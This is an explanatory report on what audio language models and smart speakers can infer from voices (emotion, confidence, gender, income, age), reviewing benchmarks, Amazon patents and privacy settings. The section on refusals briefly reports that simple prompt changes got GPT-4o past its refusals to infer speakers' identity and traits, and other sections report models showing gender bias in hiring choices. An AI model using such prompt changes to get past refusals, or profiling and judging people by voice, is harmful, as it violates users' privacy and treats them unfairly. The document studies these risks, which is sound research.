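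*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash also acts on cues in the sound, beyond what the words could explain. On 34 test cases with human speech, it scored 0.30 higher than a system that used a transcript. However, the author recorded all of that speech and knew the hypothesis, and the results on emotion come almost entirely from one synthetic voice. LISTEN's account therefore needs updating for strong emotions, but not yet for mild ones in everyday requests.

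### Whether a voice reveals what someone feels

Even if a smart speaker recognized expressed emotion perfectly, it could still be wrong about what a person feels. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) made this argument about faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but are often angry without scowling, and also scowl for other reasons. How people show an emotion varies with the culture, the situation and the person. The same reasoning applies to voices. Someone may speak loudly because they are angry, the kitchen is noisy or the device is across the room.

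Juslin and Laukka (2003) reviewed 104 studies and found that listeners identify emotions from the voice well above chance and that each emotion has typical acoustic cues. Most of these studies used actors, so they show that people share a vocal code for expressing anger, but angry people may often not use it.

A smart speaker can compare a person's voice with how that person usually sounds. Suppose a woman's average pitch is 200 hertz and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8. A stranger would find nothing odd about a pitch of 220, but it is 2.5 standard deviations above her average. If her pitch on ordinary days follows a bell curve, it will be at least that far from her average, in either direction, on only 1.2% of them, or four or five days a year.

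However, the comparison reveals only that something has changed. A cold or a party next door could also explain the higher pitch. False alarms also multiply when a system follows several measurements. With ten independent ones, the chance that at least one looks this unusual on an ordinary day is

1 − (1 − 0.0124)¹⁰ ≈ 12%

which is about 43 days a year.

Some evidence suggests that comparison helps. Seven models in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) were near chance at detecting pain when the words were neutral. Describing the acoustic cues in text could improve their predictions when they compared recordings of the same speaker. But when Luo and colleagues gave two models the neutral and frustrated versions of a request in the same voice, the models picked the frustrated one only 50% and 53% of the time.

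Neither experiment followed real people's feelings over time. The World Trade Center diary study came closer, but its voice measurements barely tracked day-to-day changes in PTSD symptoms. Mood may affect the voice more than those symptoms do, but testing that would require people to report their mood repeatedly and say the same neutral words each time.

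## Confidence

"Confidence" can mean feeling sure of an answer, sounding sure of it, or being a self-confident person in general. These can differ, as felt and perceived emotion can. A shy person may be certain that Paris is the capital of France, and a practised speaker may sound certain when guessing. Researchers need a separate ground truth for each meaning, which is the measurement they check a model's estimates against.

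| Meaning | Suitable ground truth |
|---|---|
| Being sure of a particular answer | The speaker's own rating, given straight after the answer |
| Sounding sure | Ratings by several listeners who have only the recording |
| Lasting self-confidence | A well-tested questionnaire, repeated on different occasions, with recordings from several situations |

None of these is the same as being right, since people can be certain of a wrong answer.

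### What makes a voice sound sure

Much of the research uses acted speech. Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell of McGill University asked six actors or public speakers to make statements in a confident, nearly confident, doubtful or neutral way. An opening phrase such as "I'm confident" or "Perhaps" helped the speakers find the right tone. The researchers cut this phrase from some versions so that only the voice conveyed confidence. According to Jiang, the collection has more than 3,600 recordings. Jiang also reports that 60 listeners gave the doubtful voices an average rating of 2.3, the nearly confident ones 3.5, the neutral ones 4.0 and the confident ones 4.5, so even a neutral tone sounded fairly confident.

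Accounts of the acoustic cues disagree about loudness. Jiang reports that the confident voices were lower, quieter, flatter and faster than the doubtful ones. *To believe or not to believe?* (Jiang, Gossack-Keenan and Pell, 2020) describes confident voices as lower, louder and faster, citing Jiang and Pell's *The sound of confidence and doubt* (2017) among other work. In a study with only six speakers, one person's habits can noticeably change the averages. *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels* notes that studies with many different recordings typically use only four to eight speakers.

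Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used software instead of acting to vary how recorded invented words sounded. The software changed the pitch, loudness and speed at random within each word. Twenty French-speaking listeners heard 880 pairs of recordings. Both recordings in a pair had the same word and the same original speaker, so neither the word nor the speaker could explain the listener's choice. In one session the listeners chose the version that sounded more certain, and in another, a week apart, the one that sounded more dishonest.

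Words sounded more certain when the pitch fell towards the end, the beginning was louder and the speech was faster. Average pitch made no reliable difference. The same features made a word sound honest. A listener's choices in the honesty and certainty sessions matched 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even when people judged the same pair for certainty twice, they gave the same answer only 70% of the time.

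The researchers then applied these patterns to the original recordings of eight of the invented words. French, English and Spanish listeners rated how certain the recordings sounded in much the same way, although the English and Spanish groups had no exposure to French. Judgements of honesty depended more on the listener. When 20 people believed that the speakers might be bluffing at poker, eight judged the doubtful-sounding voices more dishonest, seven the certain-sounding ones, and five showed no clear preference. Software that detects these patterns would therefore need information about the situation to distinguish doubt from dishonesty.

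### Whether the speaker is actually unsure

*Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (Pon-Barry and Shieber, 2011) compared how sure people felt with how sure they sounded. Twenty native English speakers each completed 30 sentences. In one, the experimenter asked how to get from Harvard to the Silver Line, a Boston transit route, and the speaker saw "Take the red line to ___". Two station names then appeared, and 1.5 seconds later a beep cued the speaker to choose one and read the whole sentence aloud. Other sentences offered rare words such as "spoffish", so that even well-read people would sometimes have to guess.

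All the speakers therefore used the same wording, except for the words they chose themselves. After each sentence, they rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners, who did not know the questions, rated how certain the speakers sounded.

The speakers' ratings of their own certainty had a correlation of 0.42 with the listeners' average ratings, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Listeners mostly overestimated certainty. Their average rating was more than one point above the speaker's own for 41% of the recordings and more than one point below it for 8%. When the researchers reduced both ratings to "certain" or "uncertain", the two ratings matched 64% of the time. Some speakers sounded like radio broadcasters even when they felt unsure, and others sounded meek when they felt certain.

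Pon-Barry and Shieber also trained simple models on pitch, loudness and timing, and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. One model sorted recordings into three categories by how certain they sounded. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common category. Measuring the chosen word separately from the rest of the sentence raised the model's accuracy to 75%. A model given only facts such as the word's length and rarity was right 51% of the time, so the choice of word does not explain the result.

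Predicting how certain the speakers felt was harder. With two categories, a model using the voice was right 66.3% of the time, against 52.3% for always choosing the more common category. A model given only whether the speaker had answered correctly was right 72.5% of the time. Adding the listeners' ratings and the voice measurements raised this to 75.3%.

Later experiments used much shorter answers. *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* (Goupil and Aucouturier, 2021) tested 40 people who spoke without an audience. An invented word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds. The participant then chose between two similar words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", said the choice aloud and rated their confidence. A classifier using pitch, loudness and duration scored 56.3% at separating sure answers from unsure ones, compared with 50.5% when the researchers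 shuffled the labels. The same people could appear in both the training and test data, so the score might be lower for new speakers.

In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026) asked 40 students to learn the English translations of Lithuanian words. The students gave 5,186 usable spoken answers and rated their confidence in each. Confidence correlated at −0.12 with how steeply the pitch rose towards the end, 0.06 with loudness and −0.18 with articulation rate (syllables per second). If these three cues did not overlap, they would together account for about 5% of the variation in confidence. Whether the answer was correct correlated with confidence at 0.39, which on its own accounts for 15% of the variation.

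These experiments allow a comparison between the cues that make a short word sound certain and those that accompany real certainty.

| Cue | Makes a word sound certain | Accompanies actual certainty in one-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falling pitch at the end | Yes | Yes, in both experiments |
| Loudness | Yes, especially at the start | Slightly, but it follows correctness more closely |
| Speed | Faster | Slower, in both experiments |
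| Average pitch | No reliable effect | No reliable difference in Goupil and Aucouturier's experiment |

Slow speech can accompany certainty in a speaker but suggest doubt to listeners, so a system trained on listeners' impressions might classify a speaker who is certain as doubtful. Goupil and Aucouturier suggest that how speed relates to confidence depends on the task, which would make it risky to apply a rule from a vocabulary test to speech in a kitchen.

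Some newer systems measure only how sure people sound, as Wynn and Wang (2026) state explicitly about theirs in *A Semi-Supervised Framework for Speech Confidence Detection using Whisper*. Seven people rated 600 clips, each 5 to 12 seconds long, as low, medium or high in confidence. A single person's ratings had a reliability of 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all seven had a reliability of 0.87. A model combining Whisper's embeddings with acoustic measurements had an F1 score of 0.751, averaged equally across the three levels.

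That score does not isolate the voice, because the clips contained different words. They also came from sources as different as TED talks, podcasts and beginners' speech contests. If the contest recordings received lower ratings, the model could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the type of recording.

*ArguScale* (2026) describes a tool that monitors classroom discussions as they happen. It detected every utterance that at least two of three researchers had labelled uncertain, but 23% of its flags were false alarms. Some came from speakers who habitually raised their pitch at the end of an utterance. The analysis took about a quarter of a second per utterance on a small server, so computing cost is unlikely to stop a company from using such a detector. Feng and colleagues turn a model's labels into written descriptions, for example that a woman's speech "sounds confused and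 hesitant". Such a description may match what listeners perceive without showing that the woman is unsure of anything.

### Self-confidence as a lasting trait

The evidence for reading lasting self-confidence from a voice is much weaker. None of the experiments above compared people's voices with a questionnaire on self-confidence. Goupil and Aucouturier came closest by calculating each person's confidence bias, their average confidence minus their average accuracy. The voices of people with a larger bias did not differ more between sure and unsure answers, but this does not test whether their voices sounded more confident overall.

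Comparing the voices of more and less confident groups can easily mislead. The review *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* mentions research in settings where confidence is usually high or low, such as when an authority figure gives instructions or untrained people speak in public. Those speakers also differ in experience, surroundings and what they say, any of which could affect their voices.

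In *Heart Rate as a Proxy Measure to Assess Human Confidence*, Battula, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) estimate breathing from speech, heart rate from breathing, and confidence from heart rate. An error at any step affects the next, and heart rate also rises for reasons unrelated to confidence, such as climbing stairs. Even a perfect heart-rate estimate would describe the person's state at that moment, not their character.

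Listeners judge people's character from their voices. Goupil and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which lower pitch made speakers seem much more dominant. In an article by Philip Fine, Pell warns that employers may overlook qualified applicants who sound unsure. A model trained on such impressions would learn to repeat them. The same applies to other personality traits if the training labels come from strangers' ratings.

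These impressions also depend on who is speaking. *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence* (Roche, 2023) tested short replies such as "yeah" and "no". When listeners judged only one talker, they rated rising pitch as less confident in a female voice than in a male-pitched one. The difference disappeared when they judged many talkers. Listeners also rated "yeah" as less confident than "no" overall.

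Jiang and colleagues played English-speaking Canadians statements such as "She has access to the building", spoken in a confident or doubtful voice and in the listeners' own dialect, another regional accent or a foreign accent. Both tone and accent affected how believable the statements seemed. When speakers shared the listeners' dialect, early brain responses differed between confident and doubtful voices, but for speakers with other accents this effect was different or absent. Ratings from listeners who share one dialect may therefore be a poor ground truth for speakers of another.

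People speaking a second language may pause to search for a word even when they are sure what they mean. *ArguScale*'s separate hesitation detector sometimes gave false positives for less fluent English speakers, who often used fillers and pauses. An assistant that treated these fillers and pauses as signs of low self-confidence would mistake limited fluency for a personality trait.

### A short command with rising pitch

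None of the experiments above recorded people giving short household commands and asked them how sure they were. These commands are similar in length to the one-word answers, but unlike those answers, they aren't right or wrong, so researchers would first have to decide what the user might be unsure about.

A short command may also contain no pauses, which are one of the best cues to confidence. In Pon-Barry and Shieber's recordings, the total amount of silence correlated at −0.64 with how certain a person sounded, while speaking rate correlated at only 0.09. The delay before a command might help, since Duchi, Kristoff and colleagues found that late starts and rising pitch helped listeners judge confidence. But a user who pauses after the wake word may just be waiting for the device's light to come on.

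A user who says "turn the oven off?" with rising pitch may be unsure whether the oven is on or whether dinner is ready. The user may also be softening the order to be polite, or asking for confirmation. Wilschut and colleagues note that people interpret rising statements in all these ways. In some dialects, statements often end with a rise, and Goupil and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to speakers of those dialects.

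Some invented numbers show how much the user's habits matter. Out of 100 such requests, a user is unsure in 10. The pitch rises in 6 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90. The probability that the user is unsure, given a rise, is

6 ÷ (6 + 18) = 25%

If a user's dialect produces a rise in pitch in 60% of requests, sure or unsure, then 6 ÷ (6 + 54) = 10% of the requests with a rise are unsure. This is the same as the share among all requests, so the rise adds no information. If a user raises the pitch in 6 of the 10 unsure requests but only 4 of the 90 sure ones, the share is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%. To tell these cases apart, an assistant would need many earlier recordings of the user and a record of which requests the user had been unsure about.

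The speaker could often respond sensibly without deciding which meaning the user intended. Turning the oven off and saying so would suit most of these meanings. If the request were "turn the oven on?", a mistake could be more dangerous, so asking for confirmation would make sense whatever the user's tone.

Punctuation can carry information from the voice into a transcript. When someone says "turn the oven off" as a question, only the pitch distinguishes it from a command. If speech recognition software adds a question mark because of the pitch, a language model that receives only text can respond to that information. A transcript-only baseline should therefore leave out punctuation.

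## What audio language models take from the voice and what from the words

Researchers trained most of the systems in the studies above to estimate a single trait, but audio language models learn mainly from general tasks, such as transcribing speech and answering questions about sound. If these models can also describe a speaker, a company that puts one in a smart speaker could profile users without building a separate system to do it.

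Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, tested how well audio language models profile speakers, using public recordings and scenes from television dramas. The models were weak at this on their own. Accuracy improved when a text-only language model questioned the audio model about what it heard and checked its reasoning. But the recordings also contained revealing words and background sounds, and the labels for the dramas described the characters, not the actors whose voices the models heard.

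### The HearSay benchmark

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, January 2026) is a larger benchmark that was meant to isolate the voice. The researchers collected 22,064 clips and asked 13 models about eight attributes. Most clips came from videos of public lectures, and the labels came from the speakers' official biographies and other public records. The weight labels came from a dataset of 345 speakers. For health, the researchers used coughs, laughter, sighs and throat-clearing instead of speech.

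The researchers prompted each model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler", ignore what the speaker said and judge only the sound. They used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to check whether each answer matched the label, and counted refusals as wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent. The chance column shows the accuracy expected from random guessing if all categories were equally common, and the average covers the nine models the researchers classed as open.

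| Attribute | Categories | Chance | Open-model average | Lowest of 13 | Highest of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 4.3 | 96.4 |
| Health | 2 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 4.4 | 49.6 |
| Income | 3 | 33.3 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 61.2 |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 8.0 | 47.2 |
| Age | 4 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 2.6 | 50.3 |
| Education | 4 | 25.0 | 14.5 | 0.1 | 58.3 |
| Weight | 4 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 |
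| Accent | 7 | 14.3 | 25.9 | 6.5 | 54.1 |

On average, the open models did very well on gender, beat chance on accent and did slightly better than chance on age. They matched chance on weight and fell below it on everything else. No model beat chance on health. In one success the researchers present, a model judged a speaker to be ill because of a low, tired-sounding sigh.

The researchers stress that Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 61% on income and 58% on education. No other model beat chance on education, and only three others did on income. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored just 8% on social stratum, although it refused almost none of those questions. If it could infer wealth from a voice, it should have done better on social stratum.

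Its high scores may also depend on reasoning step by step before answering. Wang, Lin and colleagues report that this reasoning raised the model's accuracy on accent by 22.1 points, to about 4.5 times what it was without it. The model's 28.4% in their main results fits those figures only if it already includes the gain, since subtracting 22.1 leaves 6.3, and 28.4 is about 4.5 times that. If the model's income score also includes its gain of 10.8 points, the model scored about 50% on income without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning made some other models worse.

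### Whether HearSay isolates the voice

The researchers also gave models transcripts of the clips to test whether the words were responsible. Even the best scores from transcripts were well below random guessing, so they concluded that the information came from the voice.

But a model that learned nothing from a transcript and simply picked a category would score at chance, not below it. The low scores suggest that models refused or gave answers that the judge could not match to a label. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions about income and gets 60% of the others right. Its score is

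0.4 × 0.6 = 24%

which is below the 33% expected from guessing, even though the words clearly helped. A fairer control would make the model choose from a list and report refusals separately.

The audio results have the same problem. OpenAI's audio model refused 63% of the questions about gender and was right on 4% of all clips, or about 12% of those it did not refuse. Kimi-Audio, a Chinese open model, refused only 6% of the questions about income but scored 2%. The published prompt does not list the categories, so a model could give a reasonable answer that fits none of them. The judge may also have been too lenient at times. The published examples of success include "50-60 years old" for both a "senior adult" and an "elderly" speaker, which are separate categories.

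The income scores are also hard to compare with chance. MERaLiON, an open model, had the second-highest score, 51.7%, but its answers followed much the same pattern when it received empty audio. The researchers attribute its income answers to habit rather than to the audio. If the three income categories were equally common, a model that ignored the audio would score 33%, whichever answers it favoured. So either the categories are unequal or the judge accepted some wrong answers. If about half the speakers belong to one income group, a model could score about 50% by always naming that group, which would make Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61% much less impressive.

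Lecture recordings can also reveal a speaker's background in ways that have little to do with the voice. Someone with a doctorate may be recorded at a university with a good microphone, and a teenager at a school event. Some lecturers are well known, so a model might recognise them from its training data. Wang, Yang and colleagues reduced the risk of such recognition by choosing dramas that premiered after September 2024.

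The models also appear to have used the words despite their instructions. In the published examples, one model cites a speaker's "vocabulary and sentence structure" as evidence of being middle class, and another mentions a formal academic setting when inferring a doctorate. Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these two suggest that the test did not isolate the voice.

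The evidence for accent is better, because at least some of the accent clips seem to have identical words. Several models' explanations quote words such as "Stella", "snack" and "slabs", which appear in the paragraph that everyone reads in the Speech Accent Archive. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly among seven categories 54% of the time.

### When voice and words disagree

A high score for gender, which looks like the most reliable result in HearSay, does not show whether a model relies more on the voice or the words. An experiment by Liu and colleagues, published in September 2026, can show this because it uses stereotyped topics to make the words conflict with the voice. It used 180 recordings in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and a check confirmed that the topic did not change how male or female the synthetic voices sounded.

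The table shows how often each of the five models misjudged the speaker's gender. A clash means a male voice discussing a feminine topic or a female voice discussing a masculine one.

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% | 24.3 |
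| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 3.4 |

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. The odds ratio is the number by which the odds of "female" are multiplied when the topic changes from masculine to neutral, or from neutral to feminine, while the voice stays the same. If a model labels a voice female 10% of the time on a masculine topic, it would do so about 71% of the time on a neutral topic with a ratio of 21.9, and about 16% of the time with a ratio of 1.7.

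OpenAI's model did worst, with errors in 90% of all clashes. But Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in the English and Spanish clashes, and Gemini followed the voice in 80% of the English ones, so the researchers' conclusion that every model judges gender by the content and not the voice is too strong. GLM-4-Voice has the lowest odds ratio, but it was wrong about half the time even on neutral topics, so the low ratio doesn't show that it can judge gender from the voice. Each clash figure is based on at most 20 recordings, with one voice per gender in each language.

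The effect also appeared when the models weren't asked directly about gender. When they had to use "he" or "she" in summarising a passage, the share of OpenAI's summaries with "she" rose from 8% for masculine topics to 52% for feminine ones. Half of the voices were female for both kinds of topic.

These results help explain how a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Step-Audio 2 mini identified gender correctly in 95% of HearSay's clips but was wrong in half of the English clips where the voice and the words clashed. If few of HearSay's lecturers speak on subjects associated with the other gender, its clips would rarely expose this weakness. The neutral topics are most like a request to set a timer, and even on those only Gemini was nearly always right.

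### How a model can hear a trait and not use it

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) paired recordings with contradictory text, such as a woman's voice with a written claim that the speaker was a man. Across six models, the answer followed the text in 78% of conflicts on average. One possible explanation for such errors is that the sound of the voice never reaches the part of the model that produces the answer, but the paper ruled this out for Qwen2-Audio, an open model.

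A simple classifier predicted the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal numbers with 100% accuracy, even at the point where the sound enters the language model. The researchers estimated that the text contributed about 18 times as much as the sound to the model's answer.

The researchers also traced how the false claim in the text influenced the answer. A language model processes its input as tokens, small units of text or sound, and each token can draw information from earlier ones. Blocking the answer from drawing directly on the claim made no difference, because other tokens had already picked it up and passed it on. But when the model wrote a free-form answer and the researchers blocked every new token from drawing on the claim in the model's middle layers, the share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. Amplifying the sound inside the model did not help. Training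 may be the cause, since these models learn largely from tasks such as transcription, which depend on the words rather than the speaker.

The experiment is of limited use for understanding smart speakers because the false claim was supplied as text alongside the audio, whereas an assistant usually receives the words and the voice in one recording. *DEAF* (2026) similarly reports that, in other tests, models were sensitive to changes in the sound but favoured the text when the two conflicted. Chen and colleagues found that models relied on words in a comparable way when identifying emotion.

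A model may also recognise a trait when asked about it but ignore it otherwise. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests, such as how to use a power drill, in synthetic adult and child voices. A suitable reply to a child would mention that the speaker was a child and suggest getting an adult. Qwen3-Omni identified 90% of the child voices when asked directly, but took the speaker's age into account in only 0.5% of its replies to the requests. Gemini 3 Pro identified 83% and adjusted 39.5% of its replies. Adding the written sentence "The speaker is a child" raised that share to 85%.

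Gemini's adjusted replies are clear evidence that a voice can change what a model does, because nothing in the words indicated that the speaker was a child. However, the prompt included a reminder that the speaker's identity and manner of speaking might matter. Ordinary users don't include one, though a company could put it in its assistant's hidden instructions.

The voice can also affect judgements that it shouldn't. In another *VoxSafeBench* task, two voices read identical descriptions of their qualifications, and the model had to choose the more suitable candidate for a job. In one case, Qwen3-Omni chose the male voice as chief architect whichever voice came first. Part of this bias came from forcing the model to choose, since offering a neutral option raised the share of fair answers across the task from 2.8% to 14.3%.

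### Whether a model's design decides the effect

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the design of an audio language model determines how much the speaker's voice affects its answers. It used 58,492 short descriptions of people, with questions that invite stereotyped answers. Sixteen synthetic voices, male and female, American and British, read each description aloud. The questions and possible answers were given as text.

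The researchers compared two models, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. LLaMA-Omni's answers differed significantly between male and female voices on questions about gender identity, race and socioeconomic status, and between accents on questions about gender identity and socioeconomic status. Qwen2-Audio's answers showed no significant differences. The researchers had expected the voice to influence Qwen2-Audio more, because its developers trained the speech encoder together with the language model, whereas LLaMA-Omni's developers left the encoder unchanged while training the rest of the system.

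Choi and colleagues suggested that LLaMA-Omni's unchanged encoder passes on the speaker's characteristics, while Qwen2-Audio's training makes its encoder less sensitive to them. That explanation is doubtful, because Banerjee and colleagues could identify the speaker's gender perfectly from the sound entering Qwen2-Audio's language model. In HearSay, the same model named the speaker's gender correctly 95% of the time. Qwen2-Audio seems to keep this information and use it when asked about the speaker, but not when answering a question about someone else. The two models also differ in their underlying language models and training data, so the comparison cannot show that the encoder caused the difference.

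The influence of a speaker's voice may also depend on how well the model can reproduce it. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, tested this with speech continuation, in which a model is given the start of a spoken sentence and continues it, ideally in the same voice. They gave four models the same openings in male and female synthetic voices, then had a text model rate transcripts of the continuations without knowing the speaker's gender. The voice's gender consistently affected ratings, such as how capable the speaker seemed, only for VAE-GSLM, which was also the only model that could reproduce different speakers' voices well. Two of the others each continued in a single voice of its own, whoever had spoken first.

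The result is plausible, because the speaker's voice cannot influence the words if the model discards it. But the result rests on a single model, which continued only 53% of the openings. The researchers also made breathy and creaky versions of the voices, which had no reliable effect on the text. They suspect that the models did not capture voice quality well enough for an effect to appear.

### Refusals and developers' rules

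Developers can also train a model not to reveal what it infers. Before releasing GPT-4o's voice features in 2024, OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about traits that the company thought sound alone could not establish, including race, occupation, personality, intelligence and political views. The model could answer cautiously about traits that sound might reveal, such as accent, for example by saying that someone sounds British. In OpenAI's own test, the released model followed these rules 84% of the time, up from 60% for an early version. OpenAI's examples of these traits did not include age or health.

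The refusals were not consistent. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that simple changes to the prompt could get GPT-4o to infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state. The wording of a question also seems to affect whether a model answers. OpenAI's audio model refused most of HearSay's questions about gender, but gave a usable answer for 169 of the 180 recordings when Liu and colleagues asked whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The two studies may have used different versions of the model.

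In HearSay, OpenAI's model refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 26% about age and 20% about health. Most open models rarely refused, with exceptions such as MiniCPM-o 2.6, which refused 96% of the questions about income. Refusals can also hide what a model can infer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% on income but refused 46% of the questions, so it was right on about 64% of those it answered, though it may have answered only the easier ones.

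Wang, Lin and colleagues added an instruction to avoid speculative inferences about sensitive attributes. Across six models, refusals rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but stayed below 1% for gender. The models evidently did not treat gender as sensitive, so a company wanting to prevent this inference would need a more specific instruction or different training.

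A refusal limits what a model tells the user, but the voice can still affect its other replies. To address this, OpenAI separately trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that it would behave the same way whoever was speaking. This may protect people with unfamiliar accents, but it could also stop the model from recognising when a speaker needs different treatment. In *VoxSafeBench*, OpenAI's audio model answered all the child's requests as if an adult had asked.

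Wang, Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in these profiling tests, on some of HearSay's clips. Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.7% on income, against a stated chance level of 33.3%. MERaLiON had almost exactly the same score in the original test, apparently without using the voice. In the new test, OpenAI's older audio model refused 45% of the questions, while Qwen3-Omni refused 0.3%.

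## What companies collect, what they have built and what the law allows

Experiments on audio models show what a company could infer from its users' voices, but the evidence of what companies do comes from patents, products and privacy terms. Patents are the weakest evidence, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention without requiring the owner to build it.

### Amazon's patent on illness and emotion

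In 2018 the US patent office granted patent 10,096,319, Amazon's *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users*. The first claim covers a smart speaker that analyses a user's request and adds a tag for each thing it finds. It checks the background noise for the presence of several people, and uses one algorithm to detect that the user has a sore throat and another to detect that the user is excited. The speaker sends the recording and the tags to a server, which uses all three findings as targeting criteria to choose something for the speaker to play. Under a broader claim, software scores two candidate pieces of audio against their targeting criteria and plays the one with the higher score.

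Klemchuk's *Amazon Files New Patent to Detect Emotions* quotes Amazon's stated purpose of providing "highly targeted audio content" such as advertisements. *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State* retells an example in which a user coughs while telling Alexa about being hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup and, when the user declines, offers to order cough drops. The user mentions hunger but not illness, so the offer of cough drops depends on the sound of the cough. Detecting a sore throat from ordinary speech would be harder than detecting a cough, which is a distinct noise.

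According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Patent Enables Alexa To Detect Illness Via Voice*, the patent also covers detecting boredom, fear, crying, tiredness, accent, age and gender. The article reports that Amazon plans to target advertisements using what Alexa detects, but the patent is not evidence of such a plan.

Other inventors have patented uses for a speaker's age, including a "safe mode" interface that appears when the person giving a voice command is classified as a child (uspto.report). The age analysis can run on the device or on a server.

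### Features that reached users

Amazon did sell one product that assessed people's voices. The Halo Band, a fitness wristband launched in 2020, used microphones to measure the speed, pitch, rhythm and intensity of the wearer's speech and infer their mood, according to *Amazon Halo No More* (2023). Mozilla's *Amazon Halo Band* (2022) adds that it rated the voice's tone, energy and positivity, which Amazon said would "help strengthen communication". Amazon ended support for Halo on 31 July 2023 and told customers it would delete their remaining health data after 1 August (Amazon, 2023).

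The band shows that Amazon had built software for paralinguistic inference and was willing to sell it. It is not evidence that an Echo runs the same software. Unlike an Echo, the band was meant to assess the person who bought it, and its microphone was on the wearer's wrist.

In VentureBeat's *Amazon's Alexa wants to learn more about your feelings*, Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's chief scientist, said that the team was beginning to analyse the sound of users' voices, starting with frustration. He added that emotion was hard to detect from a distant microphone. Prasad was describing research rather than a finished feature. The main evidence that today's Alexa+ detects mood is still Engadget's launch report.

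Recordings from one product can help build models for others. Microsoft describes emotion-recognition research that used private speech collections from its Cortana assistant, Xbox consoles and XiaoIce chatbot. The company's neural networks also estimated age and gender about as well as human labellers did. People who use an assistant may therefore contribute to voice analysis even if the assistant never analyses their voices in this way.

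Google and OpenAI both announced systems in 2025 that estimate whether a user is under 18. The signs they described come from the user's behaviour rather than the voice. Google cited signs such as searches and the kinds of YouTube videos a person watches, and OpenAI cited the way a person uses ChatGPT.

Apple said in January 2025 that it does not keep recordings of Siri requests unless the user opts in, and that it has never used Siri data for advertising. Not keeping recordings limits later analysis of the voice, but does not by itself rule out analysis before Apple discards the sound.

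### What Amazon keeps

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could use Alexa without sending Amazon their voices. An option named "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the device process speech locally and separate the words from the voice before anything left the home, so the audio never reached Amazon's cloud. Amazon ended the option as it added generative AI to Alexa, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

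The remaining settings take effect after the upload. Users can delete recordings one by one or all at once, or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. If they choose not to save recordings, Amazon deletes each one once Alexa has processed the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days, according to Amazon's *Alexa makes privacy even easier*. Amazon warns that deleting this history can make Alexa less personal and stop some features from working.

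These settings cover recordings, transcripts and typed requests. Deleting a recording protects the user against future analysis of it. But if Amazon had already estimated the user's age while processing the request and stored the estimate separately, deleting the recording might not remove it.

Amazon's advertising terms have a similar gap. In *Interest-Based Ads* (2025), a notice for UK customers, Amazon says it shows personalised advertisements on its own services and other companies' sites. On its Indian site, Amazon promises to use only "information that does not directly identify you" for advertising. A label such as "over 60" or "has a cold" does not directly identify anyone, so this promise alone would not prevent Amazon from using one. Customers can turn off interest-based advertisements.

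### Who else receives the words or the voice

Someone with only a transcript cannot analyse the voice, although punctuation and recognition errors can carry traces of it. The privacy risk from an outsider therefore depends on whether they receive the audio or only the transcript.

| Recipient | What it usually receives | Could it analyse the voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of an Alexa skill | The recognised request, as structured text | No |
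| Advertiser | Access to a group of users | No, but Amazon could do it on the advertiser's behalf |
| Human reviewer | A recording and its transcript | Yes, by ear |
| Cloud voice-analysis firm | Whatever its client sends, often audio | Yes, if it receives audio |
| Police | Stored records covered by a legal order | Yes, if recordings are among them |
| Attacker inside a user's account | The saved history | Yes, if the user saves recordings |

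A skill is an app that an outside developer makes for Alexa. When someone answers a question in a quiz skill, Amazon's software converts the spoken answer to text and sends that to the developer. The developer can learn a great deal from what people say, but does not receive the audio and so cannot hear, for example, that someone is hoarse.

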